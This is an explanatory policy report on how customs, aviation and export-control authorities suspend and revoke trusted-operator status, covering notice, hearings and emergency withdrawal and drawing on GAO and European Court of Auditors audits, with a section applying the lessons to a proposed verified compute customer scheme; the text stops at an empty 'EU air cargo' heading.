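# Suspending and revoking trusted-operator status: speed, notice and appeal, from cargo security to compute customers

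## Trusted status and what a firm loses with it

Trusted status is official recognition that a firm presents a low security risk. Customs, aviation and export-control authorities grant it to firms that submit to vetting and agree to follow security rules. In return, the firm gets fewer cargo inspections, faster lanes at the border, or permission to ship without applying for a separate licence each time. This helps the authority too, because inspectors cannot open every container and would rather spend their time on firms they know less about.

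A trusted firm whose security has failed is more dangerous than an unknown one because inspectors check its cargo less often. Authorities therefore need a way to withdraw trusted status, and they have to decide how quickly to act and how much of a hearing to give a firm that may have done nothing wrong.

### The main programmes

The US customs scheme is the voluntary Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has run since November 2001. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, states that CTPAT had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. Members accounted for over 51 percent of US cargo imports by value in fiscal year 2023. About 30 percent of members are importers; the rest include trucking firms, foreign manufacturers, customs brokers and shipping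 lines.

An applicant documents that it meets CBP's minimum security criteria, which include written procedures for container seals, barriers around cargo yards, checks on prospective employees and a process for screening business partners. CBP then places the firm in one of three tiers. A Tier 1 ("certified") member has passed the paper review and receives conditional benefits. A Tier 2 ("validated") member has also had a visit from a CBP specialist, who confirmed that the firm does what it documented. A Tier 3 ("exceeding") member has practices that go beyond the minimum.

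Members benefit largely through lower risk scores. CBP's targeting system scores each arriving shipment, and a higher tier can lower that score, which makes an examination less likely. Officers may still examine any shipment they choose. Members can also use dedicated lanes at land ports, and GAO counts 45 countries where they are eligible for reduced inspections under agreements between customs services.

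The EU's counterpart is the authorised economic operator, or AEO. One member state's customs authority grants the status and all the others recognise it. The European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme* has two authorisations, which a firm can hold singly or together:

- AEOC, for customs simplification, requires a clean customs and tax record, good record-keeping, solvency and professional competence. It makes it easier to qualify for simplified customs procedures.
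- AEOS, for security and safety, has the same first three requirements but puts security measures in place of the competence test. It brings fewer security controls and recognition by customs services in some countries outside the EU.

According to the EU guidelines in Agencia Tributaria's *Fewer physical and documentary controls* (2016), both kinds of holder get fewer checks than other traders, though customs may still inspect their goods in response to a specific threat. A firm with only an AEOC gets none of the security benefits.

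These rules are about to change. EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026), the official text of a new Union Customs Code dated 16 September 2026, repeals the 2013 code. The new code entered into force that month, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) reported, but most of it does not apply yet. Negotiators agreed in March that it would generally apply from 12 months after publication, according to the summary in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). On that timetable, the 2013 rules on AEOs will still govern withdrawals until September 2027.

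The new code keeps the AEO and obliges customs authorities to monitor each holder's compliance at least every three years. It also adds a more demanding status, "Trust and Check". According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the trader opens its electronic records to customs and may in return be allowed to release goods on the authorities' behalf. Finnish Customs' *EU Customs Reform* describes a system that would let officials follow the trader's goods in real time. A firm that lost this status would lose more than an AEO does today, because it would have been doing part of the customs authority's job.

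Air cargo already works that way. Congress required the screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft by August 2010, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) concluded that airports had too little room to screen 7.6 million pounds of it a day. Under TSA's *Air Cargo Screening* (2011), the agency instead certifies shippers, freight forwarders and other businesses as "certified cargo screening facilities", which screen goods away from the airport and keep them secure until loading. Each facility follows a security programme that TSA has approved, puts its staff through threat assessments and applies for recertification every 36 months. Freight forwarders also need an approved programme of their own. US regulations call them "indirect air carriers", meaning firms that undertake to send goods by air but pay an airline to carry them.

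EU aviation law has two comparable roles. A regulated agent, often a forwarder or a cargo handler, applies security controls to other firms' cargo. A known consignor secures its own goods at its own site, so they can fly without further screening. National aviation authorities approve both.

The US equivalent in export control is Validated End-User (VEU) status, which lets a named foreign site receive listed American goods under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each transaction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), the programme began in 2007 and covered sites in China and India at the time. The rule updated the authorisations for the Chinese chip factories of two Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix. A VEU must use the goods only for civil purposes, protect the technology,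 keep records, report to the US government and get its approval for customers in advance. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which sites and goods are on the list.

### What the authorities call withdrawal

Suspension removes the status, or some of its benefits, for a time. Revocation ends the status, and the firm has to qualify again to get it back. Either can be an emergency withdrawal, which takes effect before the firm has had a chance to respond. Reinstatement restores the status after either, sometimes with conditions. The authorities use these terms inconsistently, and some have terms of their own.

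| Status | The authority's own terms | The firm's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CTPAT | "Suspension" and "removal"; the statute has "suspend or expel" | Ordinary customs treatment |
| AEO | "Suspension" and "revocation" | Ordinary customs treatment |
| TSA-approved security programme | "Withdrawal of approval" and "emergency withdrawal" | No authority to do the work that the programme covered |
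| VEU | "Removal" from the list, or an amendment of the listed goods | Individual licences for goods that the general authorisation used to cover |

CBP also has a milder option. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, the head of CBP may deny a member's benefits "in whole or in part" when its security falls short, so a firm can stay in the programme and lose only some benefits. But CBP must suspend or expel a member that knowingly gives false information during validation.

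The section on withdrawal in TSA's regulations, in eCFR's *Civil Aviation Security* (2002), has no such gradation. TSA may withdraw its approval of a security programme if it finds that continued operation is "contrary to security and the public interest". Normally it first sends the firm a notice of the proposed withdrawal and considers the reply. In an emergency it can skip the notice, and the withdrawal takes effect the day the firm receives it.

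CBP calls a firm that returns to CTPAT "reinstated." Trucknews' *US Customs outlines C-TPAT enforcement and appeal rules* reported that, after an incident or violation, a firm must agree to a corrective plan and unannounced visits before it can be reinstated.

### Three kinds of loss

A firm that loses CTPAT or AEO status can still move goods across the border, but they go through ordinary checks. When CBP suspended the certification of Union Pacific, a US freight railway, a spokesperson said the company was still following international inspection procedures while it appealed, as Stagl reported in the trade magazine *Progressive Railroading*.

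The commercial damage can be much larger than the legal change. In Trucknews' *CTA Renews Call for Due Process on C-TPAT Suspensions*, David Bradley, the head of a Canadian trucking association, complained that CBP's handling of suspensions could have a "devastating impact" on a carrier. He cited one that learned of its nine-day suspension from its own customers. A trade association has an incentive to overstate the harm, but it matters that customers knew, because CTPAT members must screen and monitor the firms they do business with. Some will presumably switch to another haulier when theirs is suspended.

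Withdrawal can also end a firm's permission to do the work at all. A business that screens air cargo for other companies can no longer sell that service once TSA withdraws its approval. Customs law is similar for centralised examination stations, which are privately run sites where CBP officers inspect imported goods. The customs regulations in the eCFR require the operator to stop running the station once a suspension or revocation takes effect.

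The effect depends on the firm's business as well as the programme. TSA also certifies manufacturers and other shippers to screen their own goods. A manufacturer that loses its certification can hand its cargo to another certified facility or to the airline, and suffers delay and expense, much like an importer that has dropped out of CTPAT. The same is true of a known consignor in the EU that loses its status.

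A site that loses VEU status can still legally operate, but each supplier now needs a US government licence to ship goods that it used to send under the general authorisation. The harm to the site depends on how licensing officers handle the applications. If they approve them promptly, the site has more paperwork and some delay. If they refuse, a factory that depends on American equipment and parts may be little better off than a screening business without its certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2023 rule allowed Samsung and SK hynix to continue their operations in China, which suggests that the authorisation was worth much more to them than saved paperwork.

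### Why the kind of loss affects the procedure

A hearing before the decision protects a firm from mistakes, and it matters most where a mistake does serious harm and is hard to undo. An importer that CBP suspends by mistake waits longer for its containers until CBP corrects the error. A screening business that is shut down by mistake may have lost its customers and staff by the time it wins its appeal. On this reasoning, the screening business has the stronger claim to see the grounds and answer them before the decision.

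Under American administrative law, an agency must notify a licence holder before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence, except in cases of wilful violation or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. CBP's *Establishment of Due Process Procedures on License-Like Processes* accepts that this rule protects customs brokers when CBP deactivates their filer code, the identifier under which a broker submits import entries. It is harder to say whether trusted status gives a firm comparable rights, and the answer differs between the United States and the EU.

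CBP's rules for examination stations show how an agency can fit the procedure to what an operator stands to lose. A proposed revocation of the operator's status generally takes effect only after the operator loses its appeal, but an immediate suspension stays in force during the appeal. This lets CBP stop a dangerous operator at once and still review the case before the loss becomes permanent.

The severity of the firm's loss matters, but so does the harm from delay, which depends on what other checks exist if the trusted firm fails. When CBP suspends a CTPAT member, ordinary inspection takes over, so the public gets more protection and trade is delayed somewhat. This supports suspending quickly and holding the hearing afterwards, provided that the suspension is short and the firm is told about it. A screening facility, however, is part of the inspection itself. If it is passing cargo without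 proper checks, a few more weeks of operation could put a bomb on a passenger aircraft. This is why TSA has emergency power over firms that stand to lose everything, and why a petition for reconsideration does not by itself halt a withdrawal. The firm with the most to lose can also be the one with the strongest case for quick suspension, and a rule that considers only the firm's losses cannot resolve that conflict.

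### The verified compute customer

A verified compute customer would be a company, laboratory or other organisation that has passed an advance check of its identity and intended use. It could then rent large amounts of computing power from a compute provider, such as a cloud company, with fewer checks each time. The term describes a proposal more than an existing legal status. The VEU is fairly similar, but it attaches to a site that receives goods, whereas a cloud customer rents machines that stay in someone else's building.

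A compute customer could face any of the three kinds of loss, depending on how the scheme is designed. It might go back to ordinary checks, with the provider reviewing each large order before accepting it. It might need a government licence for orders above a certain size. Or the provider might close its account. For a company that develops its products on rented machines, that is close to losing permission to work.

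Timing would also matter more for compute customers than it does for importers. An importer that loses CTPAT status keeps the containers it has already received, and only its later shipments move more slowly. A cloud customer may have a job that has been running for weeks, and whoever writes the rules would have to decide whether a suspension stops that job or only prevents the next one.

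## How a security lapse becomes a case against the firm

A customs authority can withdraw a firm's status only if it learns that something has gone wrong, and trusted firms get fewer of the inspections that would reveal it. Once it learns of a lapse, the authority has to work out who was at fault, which is often unclear when goods have passed through several companies. GAO's January 2026 audit of CTPAT, which covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024), has the most detailed evidence on how CBP does this.

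The auditors analysed CBP's seizure records, the programme's list of incidents and its data on suspensions and removals. They compared CBP's written procedures with what its staff did, and interviewed officials at headquarters. They also read the detailed files of five randomly selected firms that had been involved in incidents, which is enough to show that a failure happens but too few to show how common it is.

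### How CBP finds out

CBP defines a security incident broadly, as the illegal introduction of people, or of prohibited or harmful goods, into the supply chain. GAO's examples include a truck carrying marijuana across the northern border, a train carrying two people who were entering the country illegally, and a ship carrying goods that infringed intellectual property rights.

Every day, CTPAT headquarters staff search the previous 24 hours of entries in SEACATS, CBP's database of seized property, for incidents involving members. They search one mode of transport at a time, and also check CBP's cargo-targeting and import systems. SEACATS covers only incidents in which officers seized something, so an illegal border crossing, for example, doesn't appear there unless there was also a seizure.

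CBP can also learn of an incident from a specialist in one of its seven field offices or from the firm itself. Members must train their staff to report incidents and start an internal investigation as soon as they learn of one. But the programme's acting director told GAO that, to his knowledge, firms do not often report themselves. They have a reason not to, since reporting an incident may put their status at risk.

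When headquarters staff find a member in the seizure records, they record the details in a spreadsheet called the incident log and inform their supervisors and the programme's leaders. CBP officials described their approach as "top-down", meaning that headquarters finds the incidents and passes them to the field for research. Incidents reported by field offices or firms are entered as narrative notes in the programme's database, the CTPAT Portal, so nobody at CBP could tell GAO how many there had been. GAO's counts come from the log alone and may be too low.

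The log had other faults. In 39 percent of the records, staff had left out the description of what officers seized. They had spelled the names of large ports in several ways, and more than 300 records for Newark had a misspelling, named the wrong state or did not make clear whether the incident was at the airport or the seaport. These errors matter because anyone looking for a pattern, such as repeated drug seizures from one haulier at one port, would need to sort the log by these fields.

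### Involvement is not guilt

According to the log, 480 members, roughly 4 percent of the membership, were involved in about 2,200 incidents over the five years. Those incidents were roughly 1 percent of the 215,000 that CBP recorded across the whole cargo supply chain. Two thirds of the 480 firms were involved in only one incident. Drugs accounted for just under half of the incidents.

One percent is weak evidence that these firms are safer, even though it is very low for a group that brings in more than half of US imports by value. Express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door, were involved in 81 percent of all the incidents, so the total mostly counts problems with parcels. CBP also examines members' cargo less often, and presumably finds less of what is hidden in it.

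A firm can also appear in the log without having done anything wrong. The figures for different kinds of member suggest that exposure to other people's goods has a lot to do with it:

| Kind of member | Firms involved | Incidents | Incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air carriers | 31 | 888 | 29 |
| Sea carriers | 34 | 654 | 19 |
| Rail carriers | 22 | 208 | 9 |
| US/Canada highway carriers | 71 | 240 | 3 |
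| Customs brokers | 153 | 331 | 2 |
| Importers | 49 | 61 | 1 |

The counts are GAO's, and an incident can appear in more than one row. According to GAO, air and sea carriers make up less than 1 percent of members, yet they dominate the incidents. Importers are 30 percent of members but only 10 percent of the firms involved. An airline carries thousands of consignments that other firms packed, and a broker may file the papers for goods it never sees.

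CBP's method of recording seizures adds to the problem because staff make a separate entry for every member connected with one. If two members are connected with a seizure of 500 grams of marijuana, staff are supposed to enter 500 for one and zero for the other, so that the drugs count only once. GAO found four entries with the same date, place, drug and amount, each naming a different firm. CBP officials explained that staff may log all the firms when they open an investigation, before they have decided which one is culpable. A firm's appearance in the log therefore doesn't establish that it was culpable. A cloud company's list of suspicious activity would have the same weakness if it recorded every customer whose account was connected with an incident, including customers with hijacked accounts.

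Comparisons between years can also mislead. The number of logged incidents rose from about 250 in fiscal 2023 to more than 1,000 in fiscal 2024. CBP officials said that around this time the programme began to record seizures for small trademark violations and incidents involving the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The breakdown supports that explanation, since intellectual property incidents went from none to 374, while those that CBP classed as drug incidents fell from 200 to 99. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from a change in what staff recorded, rather than a sudden collapse in members' security.

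### The post-incident analysis

Once an incident is in the log, a CTPAT specialist reviews it and may ask the firm for documents or visit its premises. Under CBP's guidance at the time of the audit, staff then had to carry out a post-incident analysis, a standard series of investigative steps, for every incident involving a member. They had to determine how culpable each firm was, decide whether CBP should suspend or remove it, and record each step in the Portal.

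CBP carried out 35 of these analyses in five years, fewer than one for every 50 incidents. Officials told GAO that staff first get more information from the firm and do a full analysis only when the programme's leaders ask for one. They said the guidance was out of date and that they had begun discussing an update in April 2025.

CBP's practice is easier to defend than it looks from the number alone. A full inquiry into every seizure of a few counterfeit handbags would take specialists away from more serious cases, and GAO did not insist on one. It recommended that CBP use written criteria to decide, according to risk, how to investigate each incident. Staff did not follow CBP's existing rule, and no written standard covered what they did instead. In the five firms' files, GAO found eight incidents that staff had decided not to investigate, with no reason recorded for any of them.

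Staffing may have played a part. In July 2025, CTPAT had 157 employees, who also vet applicants and visit members. But CBP could not say how many people it needed to handle incidents, because it had never projected that workload. One reason, officials said, was that they do not expect members to be involved in security incidents.

### How often CBP suspends or removes a firm

In most cases CBP can choose whether to suspend or remove a member. GAO counts 166 of the 480 firms (35 percent) as suspended or removed. Where staff had noted the circumstances, most of these actions concerned drug smuggling, and most of the incidents happened at the southwest border.

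The 35 percent figure needs a good deal of caution, and the data probably support nothing more precise than "around three in ten." Elsewhere in the same audit, GAO describes the 166 as records of actions, not firms, and reports about 30 instances in which the same suspension seems to have more than one record. CBP officials confirmed that one example was a duplicate. If each instance means one surplus record, 136 actions remain, and the share falls to 28 percent. It would fall further if CBP had acted against some firms more than once. GAO also found that 99 of the 166 records lacked at least one piece of information, and that in seven instances a required record was missing. CBP had not designed the Portal to export such data, so staff had to extract them from the back end of the system. GAO concluded that the data were not reliable enough for the analysis it had planned.

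CBP made only 35 post-incident analyses but took well over 100 actions. One analysis can cover several firms, and a specialist may have looked into the other cases less formally. Still, it seems likely that CBP suspended or removed many firms without the analysis that its own guidance prescribed for deciding whether they were culpable. GAO presents the shortage of analyses mainly as a danger to security, because unsafe firms may stay in the programme, but it is also a danger to firms that were not at fault.

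### The air carrier

One of the five sampled files concerns a September 2021 incident in which officers seized prescription medication in a shipment involving an air carrier that was a CTPAT member. Staff recorded that they would not analyse the incident but did not explain why. CBP did not change the carrier's status.

The carrier was then involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, over two years after the first. It was involved in another three during its suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and a new incident occurred that same day. By the end of September, the carrier had been involved in 76 incidents since its return. The data available to GAO showed no further CBP action against it in that period.

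The carrier's logged incidents rose from one or two a month before its suspension to about 14 a month afterwards. Part of that increase must be due to the wider recording described above, since logged incidents for all CTPAT air carriers more than quadrupled in fiscal 2024, from 99 to 428. But 76 of 428 is still a large share for one airline in less than half a year. To judge whether its security was unusually poor, we would also need to know how much cargo it carried and what officers found in it, because a drug seizure is much more serious than a small trademark violation.

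The 2021 decision may have been reasonable, since a single seizure of medicine is weak grounds for suspending an airline. CBP's inaction over the next two years and the lack of any response after April 2024 are harder to justify. The authority should presumably watch a firm closely when it has just returned from suspension, and an incident on the day of its return ought at least to have led to a written decision.

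### Working with the firm first

CBP explains its restraint by saying that staff try to work with a firm to correct security deficiencies, for example through a corrective action plan, before they take enforcement action. They decide case by case, based on all the circumstances and the information available. A sensible argument for this approach is that a firm that expects help has more reason to be open about its failures, and that a member CBP removes no longer has to meet the programme's security criteria.

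GAO objected that CBP had no clear criteria for deciding which cases to resolve while leaving a firm's benefits in place, and often no record of why it chose one course over the other. It did not dispute that some cases are best resolved that way. But without criteria and records, managers cannot check whether staff treat similar firms alike, or find out why a repeat offender is still in the programme. While CBP works with a firm to fix a problem, the firm also keeps its lower chance of inspection. This approach is therefore much safer if someone sets a deadline for fixing the problem, or if CBP withholds some benefits until it is fixed.

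The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, and by May 2026 GAO had closed them all as implemented. CBP now has written criteria for immediate suspensions, partial suspensions and removals, and a "Vetting Threshold" table that links types of incident to enforcement actions. Staff also consider the findings of their investigation and any mitigating or aggravating factors, so the table alone does not determine the sanction.

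Incidents reported by firms and field offices are now supposed to be recorded in the same system as those found at headquarters, and CBP plans to check a random sample of incident records every quarter. Its work plan for fiscal 2027 sets aside resources for handling incidents, suspensions, appeals and reinstatements. These changes directly address the criticisms, but GAO closed the recommendations based largely on documents and officials' statements. It will take a few years of data to see whether CBP investigates more incidents or acts sooner against a firm like the air carrier.

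### Monitoring in the EU

The nearest European equivalent to GAO's audit is *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023), the Croatian edition of a report on AEOs by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The audit covered 2019 to 2022. The auditors visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, and read five authorisation files in each country. They also surveyed AEOs across the EU, where 18,210 authorisations were in force at the end of 2022.

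EU customs authorities rely more on scheduled monitoring than CBP, with its daily search of seizures, does. The European Court of Auditors (2023) found that every file it examined had a monitoring plan with a visit at least every three years to check that the firm still met the security criteria. Some plans had no such visits for other criteria, such as record-keeping. When officials find a problem, they generally discuss it with the firm and agree on corrective measures and a timetable. They may inspect its goods more often before they consider suspension. If they suspend the firm, they restore its status once it has solved the problem or revoke it if it hasn't.

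The auditors found that the five countries had generally handled suspensions and revocations properly, and had made sure that firms got no AEO benefits while suspended or after revocation. This is a better report than CBP received, but it is based on a small number of files from five countries.

The European Court of Auditors found more problems at the earlier stage, when officials decide whether a breach counts against a firm. An authorised economic operator (AEO) must have no serious or repeated infringements of customs and tax rules, but EU law does not define "serious" or "repeated" in detail. The court found that Bulgaria treats a customs infringement as serious if the fine exceeds 25,000 leva (about €12,800), while the Netherlands does so if the offence carries a prison sentence of at least four years. Denmark, Ireland and Spain had no clear definition and decided case by case. The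 same breach could therefore lead to a case against a firm in Bulgaria but not in the Netherlands, although AEO status is valid in both countries.

Breaches can also go unreported between countries. When an AEO has a branch in another member state, the customs authority there is supposed to monitor it and must immediately tell the authority that granted the status about anything that might affect that status. In the countries it visited, the European Court of Auditors found that local authorities did not report branches' breaches of customs and tax law, so the authority with the power to suspend had no reason to reassess the firm. CBP's separate records at headquarters and in the field offices had a similar effect within a single agency.

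New legal criteria for AEO status took effect in 2016, and member states had until May 2019 to reassess all 14,707 existing authorisations in full. One of the five countries fully reassessed only 40 percent of its authorisations and partly reviewed the rest, so some firms kept their status although nobody had checked them against all the criteria.

The EU figure for withdrawals of AEO status is harder to establish than the American one. National authorities must enter every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared database, but the auditors found that they often did not, or did so inconsistently, and the Commission could not give the auditors accurate numbers. Even a complete count could include cases that involved no security failure, because a firm can ask for its own suspension to gain time to meet a criterion, and an authority may revoke the status of a firm that has gone bankrupt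 or stopped trading across borders.

The European Commission acknowledged the gaps in its formal reply to the auditors, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), and said it had been checking the quality of the data since 2021. It accepted the recommendation to monitor whether countries use the database consistently, with a target date of 2025, but noted that member states are responsible for making the entries. The Commission's proposal for a new customs code also cited findings by the Court. A recital reproduced in Parltrack's *112 Amendments of Bernd LANGE related to 2023/0156(COD)* gives divergent national practices and difficulties in monitoring AEOs as reasons to change the rules. The new code's three-yearly monitoring should catch firms that their own authority has neglected, but a breach by a foreign branch will still go unnoticed unless officials in the other country pass it on.

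## Notice, reply and emergency withdrawal

A firm blamed for a lapse may have a month to respond or no time at all. TSA can end an air cargo firm's approval on the day it delivers a letter. An EU customs authority normally gives a firm 30 days to comment and fix the problem before suspending its status. CBP does not commit to a timetable in its published enforcement notice.

All three can act before hearing the firm if they think the danger is serious enough. They describe that danger differently, and the firm's position afterwards also differs a good deal.

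### TSA's ordinary procedure

The withdrawal rule in eCFR, section 1540.301 of the aviation security regulations, covers every firm with a security programme that TSA has approved, from freight forwarders to airlines. The ordinary procedure has four steps:

1. TSA serves a Notice of Proposed Withdrawal of Approval, which sets out in writing the facts, the charges and the law behind them.
2. The firm has 15 calendar days from receipt to send a written reply, with any facts and legal arguments it wants TSA to consider.
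3. A designated TSA official considers all the available information, including the reply, and either withdraws the approval or rescinds the notice.
4. A withdrawal takes effect when the firm receives it or 15 calendar days after service, whichever comes first.

The exchange is in writing, and the rule does not provide for a meeting or for questioning the inspectors. The firm keeps its approval until the fourth step.

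The 15 days in that last step matter only when the decision goes by post or courier, and they are not a grace period. If a TSA officer hands over the decision in person, the firm loses its approval the same day. For certified mail, the date of service is normally the date of posting, so a firm that leaves the letter uncollected still loses its approval 15 days after posting.

The official has no deadline for making a decision after the firm replies, so TSA could decide the next morning or six months later. The same part of the regulations does set a deadline when TSA considers a pilot or another holder of an aviation certificate to be a security threat. The agency then has 30 calendar days from the person's reply to make a final determination, or longer if it has good cause.

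Some firms will welcome a slow decision because they can keep trading in the meantime. But a firm with a good answer to the charges has to wait indefinitely for TSA to accept it, and may find it hard to sign new customers until then. If the charges are true, the delay is dangerous for the public. A time limit like the one for individuals would help in both cases, and TSA could still extend it when the evidence was complicated.

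The periods that the rule does fix can also be extended. A firm that needs more time must show good cause, and its written request must reach TSA at least two days before the deadline. In a 15-day reply period, the firm must therefore ask by about the thirteenth day. TSA may extend its own time for good cause without asking anyone.

### TSA's emergency route

TSA can skip the notice and the reply if it finds "an emergency with respect to aviation security requiring immediate action" that makes the ordinary procedure contrary to the public interest. TSA then issues an Emergency Withdrawal of Approval, which takes effect on the date the firm receives it.

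The official also sends a brief statement of the facts, charges and law on which the withdrawal is based. The firm should therefore know roughly what TSA accuses it of, but it learns this only when it has to stop work and can respond only afterwards, by petition.

TSA may serve its documents in person, by certified mail or by express courier. An ordinary withdrawal takes effect after 15 days even if the firm never collects the notice. Oddly, an emergency withdrawal has no such fallback and takes effect only when the firm receives the notice. In a real emergency, TSA would presumably deliver it to the firm's office in person.

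The regulation does not define an emergency or give examples. It sets no expiry date for an emergency withdrawal and does not require TSA to begin the ordinary procedure afterwards. An emergency withdrawal is therefore a full withdrawal without a prior hearing, and the firm has to persuade TSA to reverse it.

The rules are somewhat clearer about when TSA can act against individual cargo workers. The agency can revoke a worker's clearance immediately if the worker fails its security assessment and "may pose an imminent threat" of terrorism or to transport or national security. The decision is formally initial and becomes final if the worker does not appeal or ask for more time within 60 days. If the danger at a forwarder comes from one employee, TSA may be able to remove it this way without closing the business.

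### CTPAT: protections that Congress left undefined

The U.S. Code requires CBP to develop procedures that give CTPAT members "appropriate protections" before it revokes their benefits, but does not define those protections. Congress could have required written notice or a minimum time to reply, as TSA's regulation does, but it left both to CBP.

The next sentence of the statute weakens the requirement further by providing that CBP's procedures may not limit the agency's ability to act to protect national security. Unlike TSA's emergency power, this exception requires neither a finding of urgency nor a statement of reasons to the firm. It could be very wide, because CTPAT exists to keep terrorists from using the supply chain. But drug smuggling, the most common reason for CBP to suspend or remove a member, fits less naturally under national security.

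CBP's *C-TPAT Information Update* (2009), a short notice to the trade, lists grounds for suspension or removal, including drug seizures, human smuggling, a failed validation, missing or false information, and conduct that shows a lack of commitment to the programme. The programme's director at headquarters makes the final decision, using reports and recommendations from field office managers.

After an incident, staff decide what to do case by case. According to the notice, they normally suspend benefits, such as access to the dedicated border lanes and the allowance CBP makes for membership when it calculates risk scores. They also carry out a post-incident analysis, so a member can lose its benefits while CBP is still investigating whether it did anything wrong.

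The notice sets no period for a firm to reply before it is suspended or removed. The first opportunity it mentions for correcting a mistake of fact is an appeal to headquarters afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that provides for protections *before* CBP revokes benefits. CBP could answer that a suspension is not a revocation, so it may suspend a firm first and hear it later. That is a fair reading of the words, but it means a haulier can lose faster border processing before it is heard.

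Immediate removal is harder to defend on that reading. CBP reserves it for "aggravated circumstances", such as false information, inadequate security and flagrant disregard for the programme's requirements. False information and flagrant disregard are plainly serious, but "inadequate security" is much vaguer, because it describes, in some sense, any member that fails the minimum security criteria. The notice does not explain how bad security must be before CBP removes a firm at once instead of suspending it and letting it improve. The notice ends by repeating the national-security exception.

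In practice, CBP has been far more cautious than its 2009 notice suggests. GAO counted far fewer suspensions and removals than incidents. Even if CBP sometimes withheld benefits without recording a suspension, it fell far short of suspending them "normally". CBP also has newer written criteria, so the notice no longer fully describes how it decides. But a member reading the notice still can't tell how much warning it will get.

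### AEO status: thirty days to answer and repair

EU customs law presumes the opposite, that the firm is heard before the authority acts. The European Court of Justice held in its *Sopropé* judgment of December 2008 that an authority must let a person respond before it takes a decision that will harm them. The *Right to be Heard Manual* from Revenue, the Irish tax and customs authority, explains that this right is separate from the right of appeal, which arises only after the decision. The EU wrote the principle into Article 22(6) of its 2013 customs code, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2446* normally allows 30 days for a response.

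Agencia Tributaria's *2016 OAS Guidelines* (2016), the Spanish tax agency's copy of the EU guidance, describes the procedure for AEOs. The customs authority sends the firm its findings and assessment, and warns that it may suspend the authorisation unless the firm corrects the problem. The firm has 30 calendar days to comment and correct it. Officials then weigh the response according to the risk. Unless they consider the problem solved, they suspend the status for 30 calendar days, which they can extend by another 30.

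A firm can therefore use the 30 days to argue that customs has made a mistake or, if it accepts the findings, to repair its fence or retrain its staff and perhaps avoid suspension. TSA's 15 days are only for a written reply, although a firm could use that reply to report that it had fixed the fault.

The hearing can also be informal. According to Revenue, officials have already met the requirement if they have discussed the audit findings with the firm and considered its comments. A firm may also waive its right to a hearing, and officials should then record the waiver. A cooperative firm and a well-prepared official could finish the process in a few days, although the law allows a month.

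#### Suspension before revocation

Customs must suspend an authorisation, instead of revoking it, in three situations:

- Officials have sufficient grounds to revoke it but do not yet have all the information they need to decide.
- The firm does not meet the conditions, but it is appropriate to give it time to comply.
- The firm itself asks for a suspension because it temporarily cannot comply.

In the last two cases, the firm must tell customs what it will do and how long it needs. Agencia Tributaria gives the example of a company that temporarily cannot track its goods because it is changing its computer system. The company can propose a timetable and give up its benefits until the new system works. Under the guidelines, a firm may not request suspension merely to postpone revocation or avoid the three-year bar on new applications that follows it.

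A suspended firm that failed only on security loses its security authorisation (AEOS) but keeps its customs simplification authorisation (AEOC). The suspension does not affect goods already in a customs procedure when it begins, so customs does not have to reverse unfinished transactions.

If the firm does not fix the problem, customs must consider revocation. Agencia Tributaria explains that the firm also has a right to be heard on revocation, unless it already used that right during the suspension procedure. This exception avoids repeating the same argument. But it would be unfair to revoke the status because of something officials discovered during the suspension, since the firm would never have answered the new charge. *Sopropé* probably requires a second hearing in that case.

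#### When customs need not wait

Article 22(6) has a list of exceptions to the prior hearing. Most deal with routine matters such as tariff quotas, but three of those in Revenue's list could apply to a trusted firm:

- The nature or level of a threat to the security and safety of the EU and its residents, to health, to the environment or to consumers requires action without a hearing.
- A hearing would prejudice an investigation into fraud.
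- The decision puts into effect an earlier decision on which the firm has already had its say.

Under the guidelines, authorities can suspend AEO status immediately when the exception for threats applies, but they should use this option "restrictively". The fraud exception can apply even when nobody is in danger, because a warning might lead a dishonest firm to destroy its records. The exception for follow-up decisions is useful because other customs permissions may depend on AEO status. After hearing a firm about its status, customs can presumably suspend those permissions without hearing it again.

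Revenue warns its staff that if they invoke an exception without good reason, a firm denied its hearing could later challenge the decision successfully, and the authority might at least have to reconsider it.

### What the customs reform changes

None of this will change before September 2027, because the 2013 code still governs AEO withdrawals until then.

The new code, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, keeps the right to be heard and the main exceptions. It adds an exception for threats to the financial interests of the EU or its member states, so an authority could act without a hearing if a firm's conduct put large sums in duty at risk. The Commission's existing detailed rules remain in force until it replaces them, so the 30-day period should continue to apply under the new code, though the Commission will have the power to change it.

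No firm can hold "Trust and Check" status before September 2027. Firms with the status cannot release goods on the authorities' behalf until July 2028, when the article governing release starts to apply.

The rules for suspending a Trust and Check trader are stricter than those for an AEO. Customs may suspend the status while it reassesses a trader whose ownership, finances or business has changed significantly, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. It *must* suspend the status of a trader involved in fraud, or one it knows has broken the product and safety rules for importers. The provision sets no threshold of seriousness, so read literally, it would require customs to suspend a large importer over a single batch of wrongly labelled toys. Officials will probably look for a narrower reading.

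The new EU Customs Authority, which The Brussels Times expects to start work in 2027, will also be able to investigate signs that a Trust and Check trader is breaking the rules and recommend suspension or revocation. If the national authority does too little, the Commission can require the member state to act by a fixed date. This should help when one country is lenient with a firm whose goods enter through another. The process will take time because the Commission steps in only after an investigation, a recommendation and the national response, so safety in an urgent case will still depend on the national authority.

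### EU air cargo

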